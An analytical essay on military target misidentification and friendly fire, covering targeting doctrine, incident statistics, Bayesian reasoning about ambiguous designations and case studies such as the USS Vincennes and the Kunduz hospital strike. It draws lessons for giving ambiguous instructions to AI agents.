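# What target misidentification records show about giving AI agents ambiguous instructions

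## How targets are designated and identified

In military use, misidentification means mistaking one object, or one kind of object, for another. During an attack, it can kill people who were not the enemy or destroy a building nobody meant to hit. Armed forces have investigated such attacks for decades, often through a board of inquiry (an official panel that establishes how a serious military accident happened), and some of these panels have published their findings. In many cases the attackers were acting on a designation, which is a label, coordinate, description or category used to specify which object to act on. At some point between the person who wrote it and the person who fired, the designation failed to pick out the right object. People now also give designations to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools, for example to run code or change files.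 Some of these actions can't be undone.

### From detection to attack

*Who Goes There* (1993), a study written after the 1991 Gulf War by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, describes the steps. An attack starts with detection, which may be a blip on a radar scope, movement among trees, incoming fire, or sometimes only an intuition. Classification comes next and tends to proceed through increasingly narrow questions, such as whether the small blob in the thermal sight is a tank or a large warm rock, whether a vehicle has wheels or tracks, whether it is a tank or a personnel carrier, and who built it. If allies in the fight have foreign-built tanks, even knowing the builder's nationality does not settle whose tank it is.

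After a target is classified, someone has to decide whether to attack it. The classification alone does not settle this, since a hostile aircraft may be out of range and a distant tank may matter less than a near one. The last step is the attack itself. Modern weapons nearly always hit where the crew aims them, so according to the Office, the overwhelming majority of fratricides happen because the crew aimed at the wrong place.

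That sequence fits a tank crew that finds its own targets. In a larger force, the person who picks the object and the person who fires are often different people, so the designation has to be passed from one to the other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, divides the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors find a possible target. In the fix step, staff confirm what it is and locate it as precisely as the attack requires. They then track it, and if they lose the track they will probably have to fix it again, because the next thing the sensor picks up may be something else. In the "target" step, staff first validate the target by checking that the attack serves the commander's objectives and that the law of war and the rules of engagement allow it. They also choose a weapon and obtain approval. In the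 engage step, a commander orders the attack, and those who carry it out must receive and understand the order. Finally, someone assesses what the attack did.

The designation of a target that planners choose well in advance may begin as a database entry. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only certain organisations may create, update or delete entries in the controlled part of the shared intelligence database. Others can propose a change and wait for a review. A crew can therefore act on a designation without ever speaking to the people who wrote it.

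Combat identification is the process of sorting detected objects into friend, enemy, neutral or unknown before deciding whether to fire. The Office of Technology Assessment describes it as combining two kinds of information. The first, which the US Army calls situational awareness, is general knowledge of the battle, including where friendly units are or are supposed to be and where the enemy probably is. The second is specific evidence about the object the shooter is aiming at. Either would be enough if it were perfect. In one computer simulation of land combat, fratricide disappeared when the modellers assumed either perfect knowledge of the tactical situation or perfect identification equipment. The Office explains that a shooter who knows where every friend is can assume that anything else is an enemy. This reasoning assumes there are only two sides on the battlefield, so it fails wherever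 there are civilians.

### The rules on when force is allowed

Shooters rarely have perfect information, so they go into battle with rules of engagement, which are criteria for judging what a target is and how to respond to it. The most important part of these rules for this report is the default for ambiguous targets, which is whether shooters treat them as friendly until proven hostile, or the reverse.

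The Office of Technology Assessment derives the default assumption by comparing two possible mistakes, attacking a friend or neutral as an enemy and sparing an enemy as a friend or neutral. Its best example compares the defence of an aircraft carrier with the air defence of a wide area. A carrier is a single, enormously valuable asset, and one attacker that gets through can disable it for a long time. During hostilities, its defenders therefore assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it shows that it is friendly or at least no threat. NATO's planned air defence of Europe in the Cold War had several layers, so an intruder that got past one would meet the next. There the defenders assumed that an unknown aircraft might be a friend unless they had positive evidence against it. Shooting down a friend was equally bad in both settings, but letting an enemy through would do more harm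 in the carrier's case.

Ground troops are usually closer to the carrier's position. The tank that shoots first has a large advantage, so a crew that hesitates may be killed. The Office graphs the shooter's confidence that the target is an enemy against the shooter's sense of danger. Two crews may have the same evidence about a target and still act differently, because a crew that feels safe waits for near certainty before it fires, while a crew that feels in immediate, grave danger holds back only if it is highly confident that the target is *not* an enemy.

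The law also supplies a default, though allies have disagreed about it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) calls for a legal assessment before any engagement. When there is doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, the doctrine presumes that it is not. The United States entered a reservation on that sentence. Its position in 2021 was that customary international law contained no such presumption, and that one might require more certainty than combat allows. Two allies on the same operation could therefore agree on all the evidence about a doubtful building and still start from different defaults.

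### Which object, and what kind of object

"Misidentification" can refer to a mistake about which object the sender of a designation means or about what kind of object it is. A crew can make either mistake without the other. It may hit the building whose coordinates it received, but the building turns out to be a clinic. Or it may know that the enemy headquarters is a lawful target but bomb the house next door by mistake.

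A referent is the object that a designation picks out for its sender or its receiver. With the house next door, the sender and receiver had different referents, and repeating the order back might have exposed the mismatch. With the clinic, they had the same referent but shared a false belief about it, so repeating the coordinates would not have revealed the error.

Official definitions of positive identification treat this distinction inconsistently. NATO's definition has two components, function and location, and says positive identification provides reasonable certainty that a "functionally and geospatially defined entity" is a valid military objective. In *Fratricide*, a 1992 newsletter from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, the phrase meant the ability to tell friend from foe through the sight, which covers only one aspect of a target's kind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define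 positive identification by its methods, such as visual recognition and electronic sensing, without specifying what those methods must establish. So readers can't tell what a crew had established from the statement that it "had positive identification" alone.

Even "what kind" can mean either what type of vehicle it is or whose it is. An analyst studying photographs of a depot deep inside enemy territory assumes the vehicles are the enemy's and wants to know whether they are trucks or tanks. At the front, as the Office of Technology Assessment points out, a soldier may see at once that a vehicle is a truck but find it hard to tell whose it is.

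### Friendly fire and fratricide

Nations have defined "friendly fire" and "fratricide" differently. Some definitions depended on whether the shooter meant to hit the target, some included neutral victims, and they varied in how much harm an incident had to cause before it counted. To compare their countries' records, defence researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States had to agree on working definitions, which were published in 2006. They defined friendly fire as a deliberate attack on people or equipment that the attacking force mistakenly believes to be the enemy's, and fratricide as friendly fire that kills. They did not propose that their governments adopt these definitions.

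The definition depends on what the attacker believed, so it excludes a bomb that strays from a correctly chosen target onto friendly troops, because nobody attacked those troops on purpose. It does include a shot at a friendly vehicle that misses, which counts as a near miss. The researchers also listed death or injury to non-combatants as one type of friendly fire event. They defined fratricide inconsistently, since their main definition ties it to any fatality and their list of types ties it to the death of combatants. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment had used "friendly fire" and "fratricide" interchangeably for casualties from US or allied weapons fired at US or allied personnel.

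In December 2026, two days after the loss of an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", as Frank reported in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (2026). The Pentagon defines the new term as the engagement of US or allied forces by friendly units. This definition excludes an attack on the wrong building, or on the intended building mistakenly believed to be a barracks, unless the people inside are American or allied, although the ordinary meaning of "incorrect targeting" would cover both.

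### How a receiver settles on an object

A designation is ambiguous if it fits more than one object, given what the receiver knows. For example, "the compound by the canal" is ambiguous only to someone who knows of more than one compound there.

A simple piece of probability describes what a receiver should make of such a message. Call the message *m* and each candidate object *o*. Then

P(o | m) ∝ P(m | o) × P(o)

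The term on the left is the probability that the sender means object *o*, given the message. P(m | o) is the probability that the sender would use those words if they meant *o*. P(o) is the expectation, the probability the receiver gave to *o* before hearing the message. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the receiver multiplies P(m | o) by P(o) for every candidate and then scales the results to add up to one.

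Suppose there are two compounds, A and B, and earlier briefings lead the receiver to expect A as the target with 80% probability and B with 20%. The message describes a walled compound with two buildings and a gate on the north side. Both compounds fit that description, and a sender would be equally likely to use it for either, say with probability 0.5. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for B, which scale back to 80% and 20%. The description leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the receiver's choice rests entirely on the earlier briefings. The receiver may well not notice this, because A matches the description in every detail, even though B does too.

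Now suppose the message mentions a blue gate. The sender is 90% likely to use that wording if they mean B and 10% likely if they mean A, where the gate is a greyish green that some people would call blue. Multiplying these figures by the starting expectations of 20% for B and 80% for A gives 0.18 for B and 0.08 for A. B's share is 0.18 out of 0.26, or about 69%. B is now the more likely target, but there is still nearly one chance in three that the sender means A. The wording here is nine times likelier for B than for A; for B to reach 95% from the same starting point, it would have to be 76 times likelier. A colleague who started with the opposite expectation, 80% for B, would put B at 97% after reading the same message.

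Troops in combat form such expectations all the time. In examples from the Office of Technology Assessment, they first assume that a unit coming from the rear is friendly and that one coming from enemy-held ground is hostile. If all friendly units have orders to advance in one direction, a vehicle crossing at right angles looks like the enemy. These inferences are sensible as long as all units are in their planned positions.

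The same arithmetic can be used to work out which class an object belongs to from the evidence about it. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge is sent to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's equipment answers with a code. A valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friend's equipment may have failed. Suppose, using invented figures, that nine in ten aircraft in an area are friendly, that friendly equipment fails to answer one time in ten, and that enemies never answer. Friends then make up 0.09 out of 0.19, or 47%, of the silent aircraft. The Office therefore treats question-and-answer systems as a way to sort aircraft into friends and unknowns, and relies on other methods to find the enemies among the unknowns.

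The formula assigns probability only to the candidates the receiver has thought of. If the sender means a third compound that is missing from the receiver's map, A and B will still share the full 100%. The formula also estimates only which place the sender means, and the sender may be wrong about the place. It doesn't set how high the probability must be before the receiver acts, which depends on how bad each mistake would be and whether the receiver can ask the sender to clarify.

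An instruction to an AI agent also designates a target, usually as part of a goal specification, which states what the agent should bring about and which objects it should act on. Suppose a user types "delete the old backup", and the disk holds a folder called "backup-old" from last week and another called "backup" from two years ago. The instruction could refer to either. The agent has to weigh how people use the word "old" against what it expects people to throw away, and if neither clearly points to one folder, it will fall back on what it already expected. The folder may also no longer be the kind of thing the user thinks it is. Someone may have started working inside the two-year-old folder last month, so that it now holds the only copy of current files. The agent could then delete the folder the user meant and still destroy the user's work.

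## What the incident records show and leave out

Most of what outsiders know about attacks on the wrong target comes from documents that officials wrote for other purposes. Each British board of inquiry chooses how to collect and analyse evidence. In the US Army, the unit that fired may begin the investigation itself, and the findings can lead to a reprimand. Congress sometimes asks auditors to review an investigation. During the air war against Islamic State (ISIS), which began in 2014, US military staff also wrote "credibility assessments", shorter documents in which they judged whether an air strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

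Researchers pool these documents to look for causes that recur. For friendly fire, usually only a board of inquiry supplies enough detail.

### Ten incidents and 200 causes

In 2006, British defence researchers published a study of this kind, funded by the Ministry of Defence. They examined ten friendly-fire incidents from the 1991 Gulf War, the 1994 humanitarian operation in northern Iraq and the 2003 campaign in Iraq. They chose incidents with detailed and reliable sources, so the ten are not a random sample.

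For each incident, the analysts first built a timeline that numbered every event and recorded its date, time and place, who took part and what happened. They then listed everything that might have contributed to the attack, however minor it seemed at first, and linked each item to the timeline. They sorted the items into 12 categories, divided into 57 sub-categories. Finally, they counted the items.

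There were 200 items, an average of 20 per incident. Communications and information had the most, with 42, followed by command and control (27), procedures (27), misidentification (25) and cognitive factors such as expectation and workload (22). Teamwork had 15, preparation before deployment 14, situational awareness 10, and physical factors such as fatigue and fear 9. Equipment and technology had only 5, the environment 3 and the layout of the vehicle 1.

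These figures count items, not incidents. One attack in which five messages went astray could add five to the communications total, so we cannot tell from the 42 how many of the ten attacks involved a communication failure.

The figure for misidentification is even easier to misread, because the researchers used the word more narrowly than most people do. Every friendly-fire attack is a misidentification in the ordinary sense, since the shooter takes a friend for an enemy. The researchers' category covered only reasons for misreading the target itself, such as its features or actions, restricted vision, poor recognition training or a lack of identification equipment. If a headquarters failed to tell a crew that friends were ahead and the crew took them for the enemy, the researchers could file that failure under communications.

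The researchers warned that the analysts had used subjective judgement to sort the causes, and that ten incidents were too few to settle how much each factor mattered. They also warned that the results understated poor situational awareness, because the analysts often filed the reason for it, such as a failure to share information, under a separate heading. They did not study how the causes led to one another.

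They concluded that the common causes of fratricide are often not technological. The low count for equipment supports this only weakly, because a count gives every item the same weight. A faulty identification friend or foe (IFF) set, like the one on the British Tornado that a US missile battery shot down in 2003, would add only one item to the count, however much it contributed to the incident.

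The US Army assigned one main cause to each of 58 cases from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam in which troops fired directly at friendly troops. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Army attributed 45% to poor coordination, 26% to misidentification of the target and 19% to inexperience, with 10% unknown. These shares add up to 100% only because someone decided which of the errors leading to each incident mattered most.

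Often, fixing any one of several causes would have prevented the incident. The Office points out that advocates of better situational awareness and advocates of better identification could therefore both be right in claiming that their approach would prevent 75% of the same set of incidents.

A study of exercises at the US Army's National Training Center in California avoided this problem by identifying what information would have stopped each shot. It covered 18 cases of simulated fratricide. In half of them, the shooter needed to know where a neighbouring friendly unit was. In a third, they needed the location of individual friendly vehicles that had become isolated. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were so close together that only an IFF device would have helped.

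### Misidentified civilians

The main estimate for civilian victims comes from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that works for the US military. According to CNA (2018), misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes the data behind such findings. In late 2008, US and international forces in Afghanistan began to track civilian harm, at first to answer outside allegations. They kept a spreadsheet with the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of people harmed. From 2009, CNA's analysts studied incidents using operational records, public sources and information from civil society groups where they could get it. They have since examined about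 2,000 incidents, including some from other wars, such as those in Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

The other main cause was collateral damage, in which forces attack a real military target and also harm civilians. Commanders in Afghanistan had assumed that civilian harm happened this way, but incidents kept rising after they introduced measures based on that assumption between 2006 and 2008. A more precise bomb does not protect civilians whom the crew has mistaken for the enemy. CNA later used the evidence to argue that some decisions should be made earlier in the targeting process.

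Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into misperception and misassociation. In misperception, forces mistake civilians for a threat because of how the civilians look or behave. In misassociation, forces have correct information about a real target but apply it to the wrong people or place.

It is less clear whether "about half" refers to casualties or incidents. The 2018 publication uses it for casualties, whereas Lewis and Ilachinski use it for incidents, and the two shares can differ widely. For *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), the *New York Times* visited strike sites from the air war in Iraq and Syria and interviewed survivors. Misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents at those sites, but it accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

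The figure in the Pentagon's own records was much lower. The newspaper used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 credibility assessments, covering strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the allegations credible, and misidentification appeared in only 4% of those cases, or about nine.

In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lewis and a colleague wrote that military reports would systematically miss misidentifications when few troops were on the ground. The assessments Khan obtained help explain why. Reviewers relied heavily on aerial video, which was often brief, and military officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases.

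An incident's classification can also depend on whose account the investigator accepts. In July 2016, US forces bombed what they believed were three ISIS staging areas at Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, and reported 85 fighters killed. The military's investigation concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians mixed in with the fighters might have died, which would be collateral damage. Survivors told the *Times* that ISIS had not been near the houses where the villagers were sheltering, and the newspaper counted more than 120 dead civilians. If the survivors are right, the strike was a misidentification.

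The 17% found on the ground depends on which sites the reporters visited, so it is not an estimate for the whole air war either. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, reviewed the same Pentagon files and warned that counts based on them probably miss mistakes. They used only the cases the military had accepted as credible, and reporting on the ground had shown that some of the rejected allegations were true.

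The figures of a half, 17% and 4% do not measure the same thing. Many attacks in Afghanistan involved ground troops who thought they were in danger, while the later figures come from a campaign fought mostly from the air. The evidence supports the view that misidentification is a major cause of civilian harm, but it does not give one percentage that applies across wars.

### Why friendly-fire rates differ

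Friendly-fire deaths are easier to count than mistaken attacks on civilians, because armies keep records of their own dead. Published friendly-fire rates still differ, even for the same war. The British researchers compiled the death counts below for the main fighting in Iraq, from 21 March to 30 April 2003. The last two columns divide the same number of friendly-fire deaths by different totals.

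| Force | Friendly fire | Killed in action | Accidents and other causes | Friendly fire as share of all deaths | Friendly fire as share of combat deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19 | 90 | 30 | 14% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 8 | 19 | 18% | 43% |

CNA gives the American rate as 17%, or 19 of 109 deaths, which matches the death toll without accidents. Whether accidents are counted matters much more for the British rate, because accidents killed more British personnel than the enemy did. With only 14 British combat deaths, one more or fewer from friendly fire would also change the British rate without accidents by about seven percentage points.

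Including the wounded changes the rate again. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of 148 US combat deaths, or 24%, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. It also caused 72 of the 467 non-fatal battle casualties, or 15%, which brings its share of all battle casualties to 17%. The 35 deaths equal well under 1% of the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed, and some analysts prefer that comparison because it accounts for how much fighting the force did.

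The 24% figure shocked people partly because military writers had long used 2% as a rule of thumb. Wherever the Office found good data from earlier wars, the share was much higher than 2%. In the Second World War, a battalion doctor named James Hopkins recorded the cause of every casualty in the unit and attributed 16% of the deaths to friendly fire, including accidents with weapons. Under the Army's later, narrower definition, the share was 13%. Definitions also differ between countries, which may partly explain gaps in their rates.

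Friendly fire also has to leave evidence to be recorded as such. In the 1991 Gulf War, only US tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a trace of uranium on whatever they hit, so investigators could recognise American fire. In the Second World War, the crew of the cruiser USS *Atlanta* found 19 hits from shells containing green dye, which was assigned to another American cruiser. Without such a trace, investigators may attribute the damage to the enemy.

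Friendly fire can cause a high share of deaths even when crews aren't making more mistakes. If the enemy hardly fires back, most of the shells in the air are friendly, so friendly fire will cause a large share of the few deaths that occur.

### The attacks nobody investigated

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks and ten of them hit friendly forces. Investigators find that radios were working badly in eight of those ten. In the notation used earlier, P(bad radio | accident) is 80%, and better radios look like the obvious remedy.

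But suppose radios worked badly in 800 of the 1,000 attacks. Then 8 of the 800 attacks with bad radios ended in an accident, as did 2 of the 200 with good radios. Both rates are 1%, so these figures are no evidence that bad radios raised the risk, even though most of the accidents involved them.

Now suppose that radios worked badly in only 200 of the attacks. The same ten accidents would give a risk of 8 in 200, or 4%, with a bad radio and 2 in 800, or 0.25%, with a good one. The risk would be sixteen times as high with a bad radio. The ten accident reports could be identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to find out how the radios worked in the 990 attacks that went well.

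The British study has the same gap. Its 42 communication items show that communication problems were common in attacks that went wrong, but such problems may have been just as common in successful attacks.

Some military data do include successes. International forces in Afghanistan gave CNA monthly figures, which its analysts used to calculate the share of strikes that harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski recount that in January 2011 the analysts saw this rate rising for several types of operation and alerted headquarters. Headquarters changed how it operated, and the rate fell again. Even this measure leaves out every occasion when a crew correctly judged a possible target to be civilian and held fire.

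Training exercises can fill part of the gap, because instruments and observers follow both sides. At the National Training Center, 3.6% of artillery missions hit friendly forces. Only about a third of missions hit anything, so roughly one in ten of the missions that hit something hit friendly forces. However, people may behave differently in exercises than in war, since nobody expects to die. The British researchers noted that soldiers may use an exercise to settle scores from the bar the night before.

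Real operations produce few reports of near misses, because a crew that almost fired on friends has little reason to admit it. The Office of Technology Assessment describes one from 1991. A US tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more armoured vehicles appeared, moving the same way. The unit had heard by radio that all nearby friendly forces were behind it. Then a gunner noticed that the vehicles' wheels showed up hot in the thermal sight, which was typical of US infantry vehicles, and called out to hold fire. If the gunner had missed this, the incident would have gone into the accident records with a false radio report among its causes. A study limited to accidents would leave out this incident and the check that prevented the shooting.

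Investigators also know the outcome. Someone who has read that the figures on an Afghan ridge were girls with sickles will find it hard to imagine seeing rifles instead. Judging fairly how soldiers interpret such a scene would require records of the other times they watched people digging on a ridge, including times when those people were preparing an attack.

The public can read only some of the reports, which narrows the record further. Fewer than 20 of the credibility assessments were public before the *Times* published its collection, and many of those it obtained have passages blacked out. The report on the strike at Minab, in Iran, has not been released.

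### What an inquiry can establish

Investigators may also have reasons to protect the people they investigate. Before dawn on 27 February 1991, a US armoured cavalry regiment in Iraq crossed into a neighbouring corps's sector. It came upon five American engineers waiting beside a broken-down ammunition carrier, mistook them for the enemy and opened fire, killing Corporal Douglas Lance Fielder and wounding a sergeant. Two Army investigating officers, one after the other, concluded that everyone involved had acted responsibly.

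The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, then investigated both the attack and the Army's inquiries. Its report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1995), concluded that the evidence did not support the officers' findings. The first officer had overlooked numerous documents and an audio tape made during the attack. The second had wrongly stated that the engineers were not wearing helmets that would have helped identify them. An Army lawyer who reviewed the case told GAO that the second officer had probably reached a conclusion in advance. Meanwhile, several members of the regiment had received heroism awards based on paperwork that described enemy fire.

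Once investigators had the tape and fresh interviews, they could reconstruct much of what happened. GAO estimated that 7 minutes and 15 seconds passed between the first shots and the fatal ones, long enough for someone to stop the attack. It also identified the checks that had failed. The commanders had not worked out where their troops were relative to the boundary, although they knew friendly forces might be on the other side. They had orders not to fire across it, and not to fire at all unless fired upon. A squadron commander then arrived and ordered a gunner to fire at an unconfirmed target without first asking the captain already on the scene for an assessment. The officer in charge of the engineers did not know the recognition signals. Witnesses still disagreed about whether the cavalry had fired warning shots and whether anyone had shot back.

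Investigators can make findings like these without counting successful attacks. They can establish that a check existed, that someone skipped it or got it wrong, and what followed. For example, the board that examined one British tank's attack on another near Basra in 2003 found that the crew had not completed the identification procedure correctly.

One well-documented case can also prove that a particular failure is possible. In the 1991 attack, some members of the squadron commander's crew had recognised American vehicles before the fatal shots, but the crew's gunner still fired on the commander's order. Accident reports alone cannot show how often a crew's warning fails to reach the person giving the order, because they leave out the times when the warning arrived and the crew held fire.

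## Labels, coordinates and descriptions that led to the wrong object

Investigators or reporters have traced the designations used in four attacks closely enough to compare what the sender meant with what the receiver acted on. The designations were a radar track number, a set of coordinates, a description of a building and a radio report of "hotspots". In all four cases, someone had information that could have exposed the mismatch before the fatal shots.

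### The track number on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and was climbing on its way to Dubai. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and many of its crew believed the approaching airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack.

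American and allied ships in the region shared their radar pictures over a data link. Each ship had its own block of four-digit track numbers and gave one to every new contact, so that all the ships could refer to an aircraft by the same number. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School (Dotterway, 1992), describes what happened to the airliner's number. This account relies mainly on the cruiser's captain, Will Rogers.

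1. The Vincennes detected the airliner and labelled it 4474.
2. The frigate USS Sides detected it at almost the same moment. After briefly dropping out of the link, the Sides reported it as 4131, which was not in the frigate's own block.
3. Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. No alert told the operators about the change.
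4. The destroyer USS Spruance, outside the Persian Gulf, happened to give the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack plane. A British ship, HMS Manchester, then brought that track into the link that the Vincennes was using.
5. When the airliner was about 20 nautical miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed the number on a keypad, and the console displayed the data for the A-6.

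Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. He meant the airliner, but by then the number belonged to the A-6. He was told that 4474 was descending at about 450 knots. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an official US Navy history, calls this report true, "but for the wrong aircraft".

The recorded data show how easily a fuller answer could have exposed the mistake:

| At about 10:22 | Flight 655 (now 4131) | A-6 (now 4474) |
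|---|---|---|
| Distance from the Vincennes | 20 nautical miles | 110 nautical miles |
| Direction | north-northeast | southeast |
| Altitude | about 10,000 feet, climbing | 11,900 feet, descending |
| Speed | 360 knots | 448 knots |

The altitudes were too close to surprise anyone, but the distance and direction could not have belonged to the aircraft Rogers was asking about. The operator could also have selected the airliner's symbol on the screen, which would have brought up the right data whatever its number was. Aegis also kept a second, internal number for each contact. The airliner's stayed the same from detection until the missiles hit, but the operators could not see it.

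Earlier, the operator responsible for identification had placed a marker on the airliner as it left the airport, then didn't move the marker for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew on, the operator's display therefore kept showing transponder replies from around Bandar Abbas. When a military code appeared, probably from an aircraft on the ground, the operator attributed it to the airliner and announced an F-14. Another crew member then put an F-14 label on the large screen in front of the captain. Like the answer about 4474, the code was probably correct but matched to the wrong aircraft.

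The crew also checked the timetable of civilian flights but failed to find this one. According to Cox, the reasons included poor light, a time-zone difference and the airliner's late departure. An officer told Rogers the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged the warning.

Even the radio warnings described the aircraft in terms its pilot might not recognise. One was addressed to an "unidentified Iranian aircraft on course 203, speed 303, altitude 4000". The pilot of Flight 655 could have known the message was for him only if he was listening on a distress channel and recognised his flight from those figures. The official investigators concluded that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The ship's crew took the pilot's silence as a further sign of hostility.

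Researchers and naval officers disagree about how much the reused number mattered. The official investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could not fully explain why crew members reported that the aircraft was descending when the ship's data showed it climbing. They suggested that stress and expectation had distorted the crew members' reading of the data, and that listeners might also have mistaken falling distances, read out over the internal circuit, for falling altitudes.

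Dotterway compared the recorded data with the crew's later recollections and concluded that the comparison supported Rogers's account of a second aircraft. The most telling detail is that two operators recalled a contact flying at about 450 knots shortly before the launch. The airliner was then flying at about 380 knots, so the speed they remembered fits the A-6 much better. The remembered altitudes are harder to interpret. Fogarty's team traced one operator's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missiles had hit it.

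An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute objects that Rogers had announced his intention to fire at 20 miles before the aircraft got that close, so the number 4474 cannot have caused that decision if it reappeared only at 20 miles. The ship's data tapes show someone looking up 4474 for five seconds, but nobody recorded the internal voice circuit, so the tapes cannot show whether the answer reached the captain.

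The timing rules out the track number as the origin of Rogers's decision, but the decision was conditional. He planned to fire unless the aircraft turned away, and waited until it was ten or eleven miles off. During that interval, a correct answer about the airliner would have been that it was climbing. That might have given Rogers a reason to stop. David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had also heard that the contact was an F-14, but he saw that it was climbing, slow and emitting no radar signals, and judged it not to be a threat. Rogers described the track number as only one piece of the puzzle, which seems about right.

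### Coordinates that became the sender's own position

On 5 December 2001 an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American soldiers and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. The bomb hit the coordinates the crew had received. Flying glass cut Hamid Karzai, who was nearby and became Afghanistan's interim leader that day.

*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), a *Washington Post* report based on an unnamed senior defence official, gives the best-known explanation. An Air Force controller on the ground used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban outpost for a Navy jet, in degrees, minutes and seconds. Minutes later, the B-52 crew needed the position in decimal degrees, so the controller calculated it again and recorded it. Then the receiver's battery died. When the controller replaced it, the receiver showed its own location,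 and the controller read those coordinates to the bomber, believing they were the outpost's.

The controller meant the outpost but sent the coordinates of the Americans' own position. The B-52 crew interpreted the coordinates correctly, so the mismatch arose before the message reached them. In the Vincennes case, Rogers asked about the number he intended, and the mismatch arose when the console matched that number to another aircraft.

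Showing its own position at startup is a sensible default for a navigation device, since most people who switch one on want to know where they are. The danger came from displaying that position in the same form as a target's, because a latitude and longitude look equally valid whether they mark an enemy outpost or the soldier holding the receiver.

The change of format would also have made the error harder to notice. To convert a position into decimal degrees, one divides the minutes by 60 and the seconds by 3,600 and adds both to the degrees. A latitude of 31° 45′ 30″, for instance, becomes

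31 + 45/60 + 30/3,600 = 31.7583°

Someone who had just sent the first version would expect the second to look different. Unfamiliar digits were therefore no warning.

If Loeb's account is right, the controller had already recorded the correct coordinates and could have compared them with those on the screen. The bomber crew might also have had a way to catch the error. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2003), which examined how US forces trained for air support of ground troops, a controller normally gives the crew the positions of both the target and any friendly troops nearby. If the crew received both that day, the two positions would have been almost identical, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether it did. GAO also noted that bombers in Afghanistan flew too high for their crews to see the targets, so the crew could hardly have recognised the Americans by eye.

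The battery explanation has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* gave the same explanation three days after Loeb, but both reports relied on defence officials who spoke anonymously and may have been the same people. Central Command, which ran the war, declined to discuss the incident with Loeb because it was still reviewing the investigation.

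The military had completed its investigation by 2003. GAO's entry for the bomb lists three people killed and 19 injured, and does not mention a battery. GAO gives no separate cause for the bomb, only causes for a group of training and friendly-fire accidents as a whole, which were human error, failure to follow procedures, and lack of experience and training.

The Christian Science Monitor's *In era of high-tech warfare, 'friendly fire' risk grows* links the battery story to a different bombing, near Mazar-e Sharif. GAO lists a bombing there on 26 November 2001 that injured five people and killed nobody. Either the newspaper confused the two incidents or the same mistake happened twice within ten days.

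The death toll is also uncertain. Loeb reported that five Afghan fighters died, while Afghan witnesses told the *Los Angeles Times* that the number was about 25. A Central Command spokesman said the military had no good figures of its own.

### A description that also fitted a hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, although the original coordinates for its intended target were correct. US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* puts that target about 400 metres away, at a compound that belonged to the Afghan intelligence service and that the Taliban were believed to hold.

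Afghan forces gave the correct coordinates of the compound to the commander of a US Special Forces team, and a controller with the team radioed them to the gunship. According to a passage of the investigation quoted by Texas Public Radio (2016), the aircraft was far from the city, and when the crew entered the coordinates, the system pointed to an open field.

Time magazine reported further details from General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan. The gunship was several miles outside its normal orbit, where its sensors were less accurate, and the field was more than 300 metres from the compound. A field could not be the target, so the crew asked for a description, which the Afghan forces supplied through the controller. Campbell summarised it as a large building near a field. The hospital was the closest large building to the field on the crew's screen.

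As with compounds A and B, the description fitted both buildings reasonably well, so the crew chose based on what it already expected. It expected a building close to the field because the aircraft's system had pointed there. The description's mention of a field would then have looked like independent confirmation, even though the crew was looking at that field only because of the first error.

According to Texas Public Radio, a sensor operator on the crew warned that they might have the wrong target and proposed another structure. The crew consulted the ground commander and the controller, then turned its weapons back to the hospital.

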